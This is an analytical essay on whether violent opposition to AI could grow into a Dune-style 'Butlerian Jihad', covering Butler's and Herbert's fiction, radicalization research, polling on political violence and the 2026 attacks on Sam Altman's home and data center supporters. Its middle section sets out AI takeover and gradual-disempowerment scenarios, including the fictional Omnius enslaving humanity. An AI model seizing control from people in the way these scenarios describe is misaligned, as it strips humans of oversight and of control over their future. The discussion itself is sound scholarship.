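# Violent Backlash Against AI: Could It Become a Butlerian Jihad, and How Likely Is It Short of Extinction?

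## What the Butlerian Jihad was, and what would count as one

The Butlerian Jihad is a fictional war in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Over roughly a century, people on many planets destroyed their computers, robots and other "thinking machines", and adopted a religious law against building them again. The novels begin more than ten thousand years later, when the law is still in force. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) today, the phrase means a popular uprising against the technology, which some writers call for and others warn against.

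Since 2025 some people have attacked AI companies, officials and data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Whether these attacks could grow into anything like Herbert's war depends partly on what that war was, and the fiction is less settled about that than the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" suggests.

### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

Critics usually trace the name to Samuel Butler, an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand in the early 1860s. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machines. A Seattle story instead traces the name to a friend of Herbert's, a lawyer named Butler who had organized residents against a freeway.

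Butler began by arguing that machines had developed far faster than any plant or animal, from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. Inventors were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Butler expected this power to serve machines as intellect serves people, and he concluded that humanity was building its own successor.

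Butler expected the machines that succeeded humanity to keep people rather than kill them, because machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. They would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly on the whole. He still concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no exceptions, even if humanity had to return to its primeval condition. He added that if readers thought this impossible, that only proved humanity's servitude had begun.

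Butler recalled in a late preface to *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. *Erewhon*, a satire published anonymously in 1872, is set in an imaginary country where courts punish illness, doctors treat crime, and owning a watch is a grave offense. Three chapters reproduce "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that turned the country against machinery.

The treatise is more careful than the letter. The professor who wrote it fears no existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", and wants to destroy the advanced ones while people still can. He gives up on total destruction because people who lost every tool and all mechanical knowledge would die out within six weeks, so he asks to destroy only the inventions of the last three hundred years. One opponent makes a serious case that machines are detachable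 limbs and that a man with a spade has simply lengthened his forearm, but the professor wins. After years of argument, much of it over a laundry mangle that washerwomen liked, the country sets the cutoff at 271 years and forbids all further invention.

A civil war follows that decision and is said to halve the population. The supporters of machinery nearly win. On the advice of professors, the anti-machinists use every known improvement in weaponry and invent several more. After winning, they wreck the more complicated machines, burn the engineers' books and workshops, and wipe out all opposition. Two or three centuries later, tempers have cooled enough that scholars collect the broken machines as antiquities, and no sane person wants to run one.

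Butler was at least half joking in *Erewhon*, and it shouldn't be read as a forecast. But he saw that a ban won by argument could still lead to war, because the people who depended on the machines would resist it.

### Herbert's revolt and the prequels' war

Herbert refers to the Butlerian Jihad only in the glossary and an appendix of *Dune* (1965) and in remarks by characters who live ten millennia later. *Dune notes*, a web page that collects these passages, quotes the glossary's description of a "crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It lasted 93 years, from 201 to 108 B.G. ("before Guild", counting back from the founding of the company that monopolizes space travel). Its chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Elsewhere Herbert writes of "two generations of chaos" in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic"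 and adopted a new principle, "Man may not be replaced."

Early in the first novel, an old religious teacher tells the hero, Paul Atreides, what caused the Jihad. People had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), a ruler who carries his ancestors' memories adds that the target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". In this account, the oppressors were human and the machines were their instruments, though the rebels also saw the machines as an insult to human dignity.

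*Dune notes* argues that the revolt was not a war against killer robots. Its best evidence is Alia, a character with inherited ancestral memories who longs for a machine as an adviser because "You could never distrust a machine." Someone who remembered machines trying to exterminate humanity would be unlikely to think so. But the glossary does list conscious robots, and in one scene Herbert writes that an artificial intelligence had once "guided" people, so the machines may have held some authority of their own. He also describes a vision of machines hunting down the last humans, but as a possible future, not a memory. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers, Herbert dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would defeat human intelligence ("it ain't gonna happen") and put the blame on how people use their tools.

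The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the oppressors were human. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* describes a ruling class of technocrats whom the rebels feared more than the AI itself. That is a fair reading, but Herbert's few lines do not say who the machines' owners were or how they ruled. The article also suggests that Herbert banned thinking machines so that he could leave AI out of his far future and write about power and society.

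Herbert described the aftermath in more detail. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, traced most of the social order of the first novel back to the Jihad. Technology came to "a specialized and codified halt", with an index of permitted machines. Trained people took over the work of computers: "mentats" for calculation, the Guild for mathematics and navigation, and a sisterhood called the Bene Gesserit for politics and selective breeding. Religion grew stronger as science weakened. DiTommaso also linked the Jihad to the rigid inequality of Herbert's empire, because rank decided who received the best training. The revolt freed people from the owners of machines but left them under feudal lords. Inventors on the planet Ix keep testing the limits of the ban, and some officials honor it mostly in words.

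Herbert died in 1986. His son Brian Herbert and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson later told the story of the war in three prequels, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). According to *The Butlerian Jihad*, a page on the official Dune Novels website, they worked from Frank Herbert's notes. *Dune notes* suggests that the notes held less than this implies, because the machine villains who return in the pair's sequels fit badly with Frank Herbert's last novel.

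In the prequels, a small group of ambitious people, the Titans, exploit humanity's dependence on machines to seize power. They rule for a century, until they grant too much access to an AI program called Omnius, which takes control from them. Omnius and its robot armies then enslave nearly all of humanity for 900 years. The revolt begins when a robot kills the infant son of a captive, Serena Butler. It lasts almost a century, includes the nuclear destruction of Earth, and ends in human victory.

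These stories point to different real conflicts. Herbert's is a war among people over AI. The machines are property, the enemy is whoever owns or defends them, and both sides may use them, as Butler's anti-machinists used advanced weapons. Past violence over technology, such as the English machine-breaking of 1811 to 1832, is direct evidence of how likely such a war is. The prequels describe a war between people and AI, which requires AI systems that pursue their own goals and can hold territory or power against armed opposition. We can't judge from past riots whether that will happen. The two wars could also occur in sequence. In the prequels, the Titans are Herbert's "other men with machines", and Omnius takes over what they built.

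### Five tests of resemblance

Calling any angry crowd a Butlerian Jihad would empty the term. Five features of the fiction, taken together, set a stricter standard.

1. Mass participation. Thousands of people in many places take part in the violence or directly support it. Sympathy in opinion polls does not count.
2. Organized violence over years. Groups plan, recruit and replace their losses. One summer of riots fails the test, however large the riots.
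3. A moral or religious ban as the aim. The fighters hold that certain machines are wrong to build, whatever the benefits. Workers who break machines to win better wages want a bargain, and a good enough offer could satisfy them.
4. Victory. The opponents of the machines defeat or outlast the people who want to keep them, including any government on that side.
5. A ban that lasts. The prohibition outlives the generation that fought for it and holds wherever people could otherwise build the machines.

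Herbert's revolt meets all five criteria, if we overlook the evasions on Ix. *Erewhon* meets the first four, but the fifth only within its own borders, because the narrator comes from a world where steam engines are common. The prequels fit the third awkwardly, since slaves who rise against robot masters are fighting first for freedom and afterwards for a prohibition.

A real conflict could pass some of the five tests and fail others. For example, a legislature might pass a lasting ban on advanced AI after peaceful lobbying, which would not be a jihad. A long and bloody insurgency could also fall short if it ended in defeat. Passing all five tests is much less likely than passing any one, because the chances multiply. If, for illustration, a conflict had an even chance of passing each test after passing the previous ones, its chance of passing all five would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or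 about 3 percent.

### The scale of outcomes, and where takeover and extinction belong

Most of what could happen falls well short of a jihad, so the table also includes lesser outcomes. Its three middle rows are degrees of violent backlash, which means violence against people or property motivated by opposition to AI or its effects. A burglar who steals chips from a data center would not count.

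| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Peaceful opposition | Protest, strikes, lawsuits, boycotts and votes against AI, without violence |
| Scattered attacks | Separate acts by individuals or small groups with no common organization |
| Sustained campaign | Repeated attacks over a year or more by people who share a cause, whether or not they share a command |
| Mass revolt | Violence by thousands of people in many places that ordinary policing cannot contain |
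| War over AI | Prolonged fighting between organized armed forces, with the control or prohibition of AI as a main cause |

The rows run from less to more violence, but a society need not go through them in order. In Butler's Erewhon, a persuasive book leads to a national decision and then a civil war, with no campaign of sabotage in between. Two governments could also fight over AI without any popular violence. Even a conflict in the bottom row may not be a Butlerian Jihad, since a war over AI between states that both want the technology fails the third test.

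The scale in the table measures what people do about AI, so it does not include AI takeover or human extinction. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not people survive. A takeover is sudden if AI systems complete it within days to months, before people can organize a response. Human extinction means the death of every human being, from any cause.

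Takeover without extinction is the older idea. In 1863 Butler imagined people living on as well-kept domestic animals, and in the prequels billions of people survive as slaves under Omnius for nine centuries. The mathematician Alan Turing had *Erewhon* in mind when he wrote, around 1951, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Extinction without takeover is also possible. People might use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, or a war over AI might turn nuclear and kill everyone, without any AI system gaining control. Even an attack on machinery could in principle kill everyone, as Butler's professor recognized when he estimated how long people would survive without tools.

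A takeover doesn't require a fight, either. The professor warns that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Some of his opponents are content with that prospect and argue that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. He expects the country to refuse. His fear is close to what is now called gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. This becomes a takeover in the strict sense only if AI systems end up in control against humanity's will, and people who had accepted each step might never object.

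A slow loss of human influence would give grievances years to build and opponents years to organize, which is why Butler's professor wants to act while the machines are still harmless. Scattered attacks might come before a sudden takeover, but there would be almost no time for a campaign, which by definition lasts at least a year and took Herbert's rebels ninety-three years.

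## How opposition to AI becomes violence in a few people

Most people who fear or dislike AI complain about it, vote on it or put up with it, but a few have turned to arson and gunfire. A person reaches violence in five steps. They suffer or expect a harm, blame someone for it, conclude that no lawful remedy is available, come to see violence as morally permitted, and act. Most people stop at an early step, and much of the research is about why a few go on.

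### From a grievance to an attack

In *Stop the Machines* (2025), the terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano finds three kinds of grievance that recur in two centuries of resistance to technology. Material grievances are about trades and incomes, as with the Luddites, English textile workers who began wrecking machinery in 1811. Ontological grievances are that technology seems to cut people off from one another and from nature, and to make them less human. Existential grievances are fears that humanity will not survive its own inventions.

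Lubrano places the most violent opponents of technology in the existential group. They have given up on regulation and want industrial society to collapse. They include insurrectionary anarchists, who think a technological elite is building a "prison-society"; eco-extremists, who side with nature against humanity; and eco-fascists, who believe technology weakens a bond between race and land. These groups would normally be enemies, but Lubrano finds that they all believe technology is a single "megamachine" that nobody can reform piece by piece, that nature and humanity need defending against it, that an apocalypse is near, and that small, leaderless groups should hasten it. He considers them a fringe that ordinary policing and intelligence work can contain for now.

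Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, argued in April 2026 that AI could also produce attackers who belong to none of these groups. He sorts grievances into three kinds by where the harm arises. Economic grievances include lost jobs, wealth that collects in a few companies, and the electricity prices and water shortages that nearby communities blame on data centers. Grievances about state and institutional power concern governments that fail to regulate AI, or that use it in policing, welfare decisions and war. Social and personal grievances include isolation, loss of identity and direct injury, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. After such a suicide, the person with the grievance may be a parent or sibling. People may also act on harms that aren't real, as in 2020, when some attacked phone masts because they believed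 that 5G signals spread COVID-19.

The two frameworks differ most over the fear of extinction. Lubrano's extremists see modern technology itself as the danger. Veilleux-Lepage classifies the fear under state and institutional power, because the people who hold it expect governments to be too slow, or too close to the industry, to stop the danger in time. If he is right, a government that visibly controlled AI developers could calm many of them, though no regulator would satisfy someone who wants the power grid gone.

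People with a grievance also need someone to blame, but when a decision shaped by AI harms them, often nobody can clearly identify the person responsible. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap. A clerk may lose her job because a company automated her department, though no executive singled her out. Software may reject a claim for benefits under rules that engineers wrote months earlier, knowing nothing of the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people then shift the blame to whoever or whatever they can see, such as a chief executive, a local official or a data center, so they can still find a target for violence.

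The early cases give the argument little support. The Indianapolis councilman whose home was shot at in April 2026 had publicly backed a data center, and the man accused of firebombing the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, knew that Altman ran the company he feared. Neither attack required an accountability gap. An attack by someone denied a job or a benefit by an algorithm would be better evidence.

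People who have someone to blame can still turn to courts, unions, regulators and elections. Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI undermines confidence in all of them because it changes in months while institutions take years or decades to change, which he calls the tempo problem. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release in November 2022. Electricity took decades to reach nearly every American home, which gave legislatures, schools and labor law time to adjust. When institutions fall behind, people who have been harmed conclude that nobody will help them. Veilleux-Lepage regards that conclusion as the most consistent precondition for political violence.

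Several surveys support him on this step. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a survey of 1,713 American adults in which anger was linked to support for violence mainly among people who felt that the political system ignored them. *Life events and change in support for political violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, compares survey answers from 2022 and 2023. People who reported "I gave up on politics" tended to become more supportive of violence, while those whose personal finances improved tended to become less so. Hedrih (2026), in *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions*, reports a similar pattern in four European countries. People who felt that society shut their group out were more likely to support violence, though their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken the link. These findings are all correlations,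 and some people may give up on politics because violence already appeals to them.

Whether opponents of AI have reason to give up on lawful opposition depends on what they want. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists temporary halts to data center construction in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. People who object to a nearby data center can see from these that lawful opposition sometimes works, but a local moratorium offers little comfort to someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years. Officials can also make lawful opposition feel futile or risky. Tech Policy Press warns that American police have begun monitoring local opponents instead of taking their concerns seriously.

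Most people who have lost all faith in politics still think it is wrong to hurt anyone, but some come to believe that violence is justified as defense. Violent people in many cultures say that they are protecting their family, community or faith, and the fear of extinction takes this reasoning to its extreme. Someone who believes that the people building AI are about to kill everyone can see an attack on them as self-defense, and can think almost any injury is small compared with the harm the attack might prevent.

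Others find justification in earlier attacks. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) connects recent attacks on individuals to the old anarchist principle of "propaganda of the deed", which holds that an attack can sway the public and inspire imitators. The suspect in the Altman case allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example". He had also called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Mangione's admirers treat him as a saint, so the next attacker may hope for similar admiration.

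The last step, action, usually happens without orders. Lubrano finds some coordination among recent attackers in Europe and North America, but mostly individuals and small cells who choose similar targets independently. Those who attack people hope to set an example, and those who attack infrastructure hope to speed the collapse of the system that depends on it. He expects low-level sabotage to continue and warns of copycats.

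### How many people fear AI

Unease about AI is now the norm in the United States. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In March 2026, NBC News found that unfavorable views of AI outweighed favorable ones by 44 points among people aged 18 to 34 and by 41 points among women aged 18 to 49, while men over 50 leaned slightly in its favor.

How much fear these polls show depends on their wording. Only 38 percent of Americans agree that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", according to Stanford University polling cited by AllSides, and people in many other countries are much more enthusiastic. But someone can disagree with that statement out of boredom rather than fear. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against overriding state AI laws, asked more political questions in January 2026. It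 found that concern was growing rapidly and that most respondents wanted to regulate AI companies and penalize them for harm. Respondents were also willing to vote against candidates over the issue, which suggests they still expected voting to have some effect.

General hostility to technology is much less common than worry about AI. Researchers tested 1,350 people and reported in DC Journal that most fell in the middle of a scale of attitudes toward technology. The smaller number who were pessimistic about technology also tended to be pessimistic about democracy and other people.

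Fear for jobs is greatest among people with the least financial security. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (May 2026) reports that 56 percent of Americans who earn under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on. In the same article, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily explained that many Americans look back on twenty years of new technology and doubt that they will be among the winners.

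Measured job losses are far smaller than those feared. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is roughly one for every 750 jobs in the country. The same analysts estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's December report. The layoff count is also rough, because it leaves out jobs that companies never filled and may include cuts for which AI was an excuse.

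There has been no mass unemployment to explain an uprising, and the fear is mostly about what comes next, but that fear can still have political force. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that people who feel their social standing has fallen are more likely to support the radical right, and that this feeling predicts such support better than their material position does. Veilleux-Lepage draws on their work to argue that automation hurts workers twice, because those who lose a job to a machine may also conclude that their skill was never worth much. A designer who still has a salary can already feel that loss of standing, which layoff figures don't measure.

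### How many people support political violence

Americans give very different answers about political violence depending on the question. For a January report, the polling institute PRRI (2026) asked whether "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* describes a Gallup survey of more than 20,000 adults in the summer of 2025, which asked whether violence for a political goal is ever OK. Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026) reports the answers of 504 adults who were asked about a physical assault on behalf of a cause they shared. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* analyzes a 2022 survey of 8,620 adults by researchers at the University of California, Davis. That survey asked which political goals would justify violence and whether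 respondents would commit it themselves. PsyPost quotes its best-known figure, the 32.8 percent in the first row below.

| What respondents accepted | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one specific political objective | UC Davis, 2022 | 32.8% |
| Patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country | PRRI, January 2026 | 20% |
| Violence for a political goal is "sometimes OK" | Gallup, summer 2025 | 16% |
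| Physical assault is acceptable for a cause the respondent shares | Verasight, May 2026 | about 7% |
| The respondent is very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes | UC Davis, 2022 | under 3% |

The share shrinks as the question moves from the idea of violence to the act. The top figure is high partly because the UC Davis team asked about 17 objectives and counted anyone who accepted violence for at least one. Vague wording also raises it. Researchers at Ohio State University used an AI system to ask respondents what they had meant by "force", and some had been thinking of legal pressure, soldiers acting as police, or historical struggles abroad. Support dropped steeply after respondents explained what they meant. The conversation may also have changed some minds, but Maese and Ritter give a similar warning about their own question. They say far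 fewer people accept assault or murder when pollsters name those acts.

Two findings are less reassuring. Zilinsky found very little support for physical violence against political figures, but nearly 20 percent of respondents supported sharing a targeted figure's location, which can help someone else attack. And in December 2024, about a week after the killing of the UnitedHealthcare chief, an Emerson College poll found that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. The poll asked about a real murder, and the result suggests that some young people who would reject violence in general make an exception for an executive whose industry they hate. They could make the same exception for AI executives.

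General support for political violence has trended downward, starting with a fall between 2022 and 2023. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that among more than 8,000 adults surveyed in mid-2025, support for violence and willingness to take part had hardly changed since mid-2024, despite a bitter election in between. Support then fell clearly, and by mid-2026 it was down on 51 of the team's 53 measures, according to Kleinfeld's *Good News on Political Violence* (2026). Kleinfeld had expected the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 to set off wider violence, and thinks that Americans saw how bad things could get and drew back. Garen Wintemute, who leads the research, says in the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* that a spiral of escalating violence "is not inevitable in the United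 States."

Kleinfeld's claim that the fall in support for political violence reached every political ideology is too simple. *Study Finds Support for Political Violence Declining* (Knighton, 2026), a post on a gun-rights site, quotes passages from the study showing that Republicans who identify with Donald Trump's MAGA movement agreed more strongly in 2026 than in 2025 with all three statements that violence may be needed, though only one of those increases was statistically significant. Respondents as a whole had also become more likely to expect a civil war within a few years, but no more likely to want one.

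These questions mostly concern the country and its politics, so support for attacking data centers could have risen even as general support for violence fell. Kleinfeld suggests that some people may have shifted their anger from politicians to data centers, and finds a little evidence for this, but too little to explain the drop. At least between 2025 and 2026, worry about AI grew while general support for violence fell, so the growing worry has not simply raised that support.

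A narrower link may still exist among individuals. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams quotes a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. In statistics, a robust association persists when researchers change their methods or account for other influences, but it can still be small.

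The association also doesn't show that fear of technology causes support for violence, because loneliness might contribute to both. The researchers in DC Journal found that lonely people and people hostile to the establishment were more likely to take a negative view of technology. Maese and Ritter found that lonely people, especially young men, were also more likely to accept political violence. Among men aged 18 to 29 who often or always felt lonely, 45 percent said that it was sometimes OK. If loneliness explains both attitudes, easing a lonely young man's fear of AI would do little to change his view of violence.

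### Why almost none of them attack

Veilleux-Lepage raises the obvious objection to his own framework, which is that explaining attackers by their grievances seems to predict millions more attackers. Hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, but when he wrote, fewer than a handful had allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He replies that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the framework. The police cannot identify who will attack from a condition that hundreds of millions of people meet. And because he counts imagined grievances along with real ones, it is hard to think of an attack on AI that would not meet the condition.

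To explain the few who act, he relies on older models of radicalization. The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam published the best known in 2005. It describes a building whose staircase narrows toward the top. Nearly everyone lives on the ground floor and judges whether society treats them fairly. Those who feel wronged climb to the first floor to look for ways to improve their position, and many find one and stop. The rest go up to the second floor and turn their anger on an enemy. On the third they adopt a morality that justifies violence. On the fourth they divide the world into good and evil and join a group that fights for the good side. The few who reach the fifth learn to overcome the ordinary reluctance to kill and attack.

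Moghaddam's order differs slightly from the five steps above because people in his model look for a remedy before they settle on an enemy. His model also fits anti-AI violence imperfectly, because he had in mind terrorist organizations, which recruit and train people on the upper floors. Someone who plans an attack alone has no such group to join, though an online audience may play part of the same role.

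Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, also psychologists, doubt that opinion and action lie on one staircase, so they describe two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people with no interest in a cause, through sympathizers and people who justify violence, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. Someone can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Most people who justify violence never commit any, and some people with hardly any ideology commit it because a friend asked them to or because they want revenge, excitement or status.

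Polls can measure only the pyramid of opinion. The gap between opinion and action is very large, even among people who say they would act. If 2 percent of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States were truly "very or completely willing" to threaten, injure or kill for politics, that would be more than five million people, and the country would have far more political violence than it does.

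The table below shows the five steps as a funnel, where each row is a share of the people in the row above. The shares are illustrative, not estimates.

| Stage | Share who go on | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the United States | | 270,000,000 |
| Seriously fear or resent AI | 50% | 135,000,000 |
| Blame particular people or companies | 40% | 54,000,000 |
| Believe lawful remedies are closed | 25% | 13,500,000 |
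| Think violence against those to blame is justified | 5% | 675,000 |
| Feel ready to commit it themselves | 5% | 33,750 |
| Attack in a given year | 1 in 5,000 | about 7 |

With these numbers, a country in which half of all adults fear AI produces about seven attackers a year. If every adult feared it and the other shares stayed the same, there would be about fourteen. Even if every adult feared AI, blamed someone for it and had given up on lawful remedies, the last three rows would leave only 135 attackers a year. That would be frightening, but a mass revolt needs thousands of people. The shares in the upper rows of the funnel are already so high that they can't grow much. A revolt would require large changes in the lower rows, where people decide that violence is right and that they should commit it themselves.

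The calculation assumes that the shares stay fixed, but they might change. A celebrated attack could raise several of the shares at the lower stages at once, and people in a group can take part in violence they would never have committed alone. The funnel also leaves out people who attack AI without having first come to fear it. Abrams distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology from those who add it to a list of enemies they already had. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, had been sabotaging railways and power lines since 2011, long before data centers for AI became a public issue.

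The same arithmetic is a reason not to treat opponents of AI as suspects. In the example, 13.5 million people believe they have no lawful remedy, and about seven of them attack. Police who watched all of them would be watching about two million harmless people for every attacker. The surveillance would also give people a new reason to think the authorities were against them, which is why both Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warn against a heavy-handed response.

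### Whether talk of extinction or inevitability incites violence

If the lower rows of the funnel matter most, then so does whatever persuades people that violence is justified, which may include warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Veilleux-Lepage suggests that scholars who describe advanced AI as a threat to everyone, and say that governments have failed to control it, may be unintentionally building the moral case against individual developers. He compares them with animal rights philosophers, whose argument that some laws protect an intolerable wrong provided a justification for people who moved from damaging property to mailing bombs. The suspect in the Altman case had allegedly written online that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction.

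Defenders of the people who give these warnings deny that the warnings are a step toward terrorism. According to an analysis published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, campaigns such as Pause AI and Stop AI express genuine public concern and do not necessarily radicalize anyone, and even groups that want to dismantle the whole technological system may pursue that aim legally and peacefully. Lubrano argues that lumping critics together with terrorists would confirm the terrorists' claim that society suppresses dissent.

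The claim that AI may kill everyone does not by itself justify attacking anybody. A listener would also have to believe that an attack would reduce the danger and that nothing lawful could. Campaigners who ask for a treaty or a pause reject the second belief, since asking would be pointless if lawful means were useless. The risk comes from listeners who accept the warning but disregard the lawful remedy, and a speaker can only partly control that. The fact that a violent man believed a warning does not make it false.

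Other critics blame the companies. In an interview with The National (2026), Veilleux-Lepage said that the prospect of mass unemployment, together with the language of technology executives, makes some people feel isolated and left with no recourse but violence. Workers may reasonably hear executives' predictions of job losses as plans, because these executives are building the technology. Altman said in July 2025 that some categories of jobs could be "totally, totally gone". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out about half of the junior office jobs in consulting, law, finance and technology within five years, and perhaps within one.

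Luccioni and LaCroix go further and hold the industry responsible for both kinds of talk. They call the alarm over AI a moral panic, meaning public fear out of proportion to the actual harm, and argue that it is unusual because the chief executives, scientists and investors of the leading companies spread it themselves. Saying that a product could destroy civilization advertises its power. It also makes AI seem to act on its own, which hides the people who decide what to build. On this account, protesters who denounce "AI" as a single menace help the companies they oppose.

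This is a good explanation of why a company might welcome alarm, but it does not show that the alarm is mistaken. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves note that some of the field's most respected researchers have warned of extinction, and thousands of researchers and policymakers, few of whom have a product to sell, have signed open letters calling for a pause.

Amodei defended his warnings in 2025, before the attacks, by telling the news site Axios that companies like his have a duty to be honest about what is coming. That is a fair point, because a government that learns of mass layoffs only when they begin has no time to prepare. It is a weaker defense of saying that nothing can be done, because that is a political prediction in which the speaker has a financial interest. The executives may have noticed the danger. AllSides reports that two chief executives who had warned of huge job losses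 have since softened their language, and suggests that public panic looked bad for business.

The two accusations concern different steps on the path, so both could be true. Talk of extinction gives people a harm to prevent and part of the moral license for violence, and talk of inevitability persuades them that no lawful remedy is left. Taken literally, though, inevitability is an argument against violence, because violence couldn't stop AI either. The claim is most dangerous when a listener only half believes it and thinks that voters and courts can't stop AI but he can.

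## Attacks on AI companies, officials and data centers since 2025

Few attacks on people and organizations involved in AI are known, and most took place in 2026. In one week of April, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilor, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and two other men allegedly fired on the same house. In September, intruders ransacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Vandals have also attacked a data center site in Amsterdam. Beyond these cases, there have been many threats, some alleged plots, and several attacks in which AI was at most one grievance among others. The total could range from two to more than a dozen, depending on which cases are counted.

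### One week in April 2026

In early April, Indianapolis City-County Councilor Ron Gibson backed a data center plan for his district that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as unpopular with some residents. On April 6, someone fired 13 shots at his house, riddling the door with holes, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson told reporters that his child was at home and that he ran to reassure him. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", according to CBS News, and the FBI joined the investigation. They had no suspect in the first days. People across the county had already been fighting data centers, but Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that this was the first violence. Gibson continued to support the data center after the attack.

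The note makes this one of the clearest cases of violent backlash, but it doesn't show whether the shooter objected to AI itself. A person can hate a data center for its noise, its water use or its effect on electricity bills without caring what its computers do. Unless police find the shooter, the note's three words are the only evidence of motive.

In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. At about four in the morning on April 10, he allegedly threw the firebomb at Altman's house, setting fire to an outside gate. Within an hour he was at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.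 The attack injured no one.

Police say they found him with a document titled "Your Last Warning". The writer called for killing AI executives and their investors, listed names and supposed addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join. He had allegedly emailed a version to his former college the same day. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported for the Associated Press that his writings in the court documents included the phrase "our impending extinction".

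Moreno-Gama faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. California also charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty in May, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

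She has also said that he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a July 8 hearing at which the court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. The defense was not asking for diversion at that time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether he did what prosecutors allege, or why.

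Psychosis and a political motive can coexist. A mentally ill man's fears still have a source, and the document names both a cause and its enemies. But if illness led him to act on his beliefs, his case is weaker evidence that others who share them will do the same.

The third attack came a couple of days later, when two men allegedly fired on Altman's house. The choice of target alone doesn't show that they were motivated by opposition to AI. Altman is rich and famous, and his house had just been in the news, so someone could have shot at it for personal reasons or for attention. National Review's opinion article *The Rising Tide of Anti-AI Violence* cites both the shooting and the firebomb as signs of a "revivified, violent Luddism". The shooting belongs in a list of attacks on people in AI, but it should not count as violence against AI without evidence of why the men did it.

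### Buildings, plots and threats

Mila is an unusual target because it is a research institute, not a company racing to build the most powerful AI systems. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who shared that fear would have had little reason to choose his institute, though an intruder who objects to all AI research might have chosen it anyway. The attackers at Mila and in Amsterdam damaged property, but we can't infer a motive from the damage alone.

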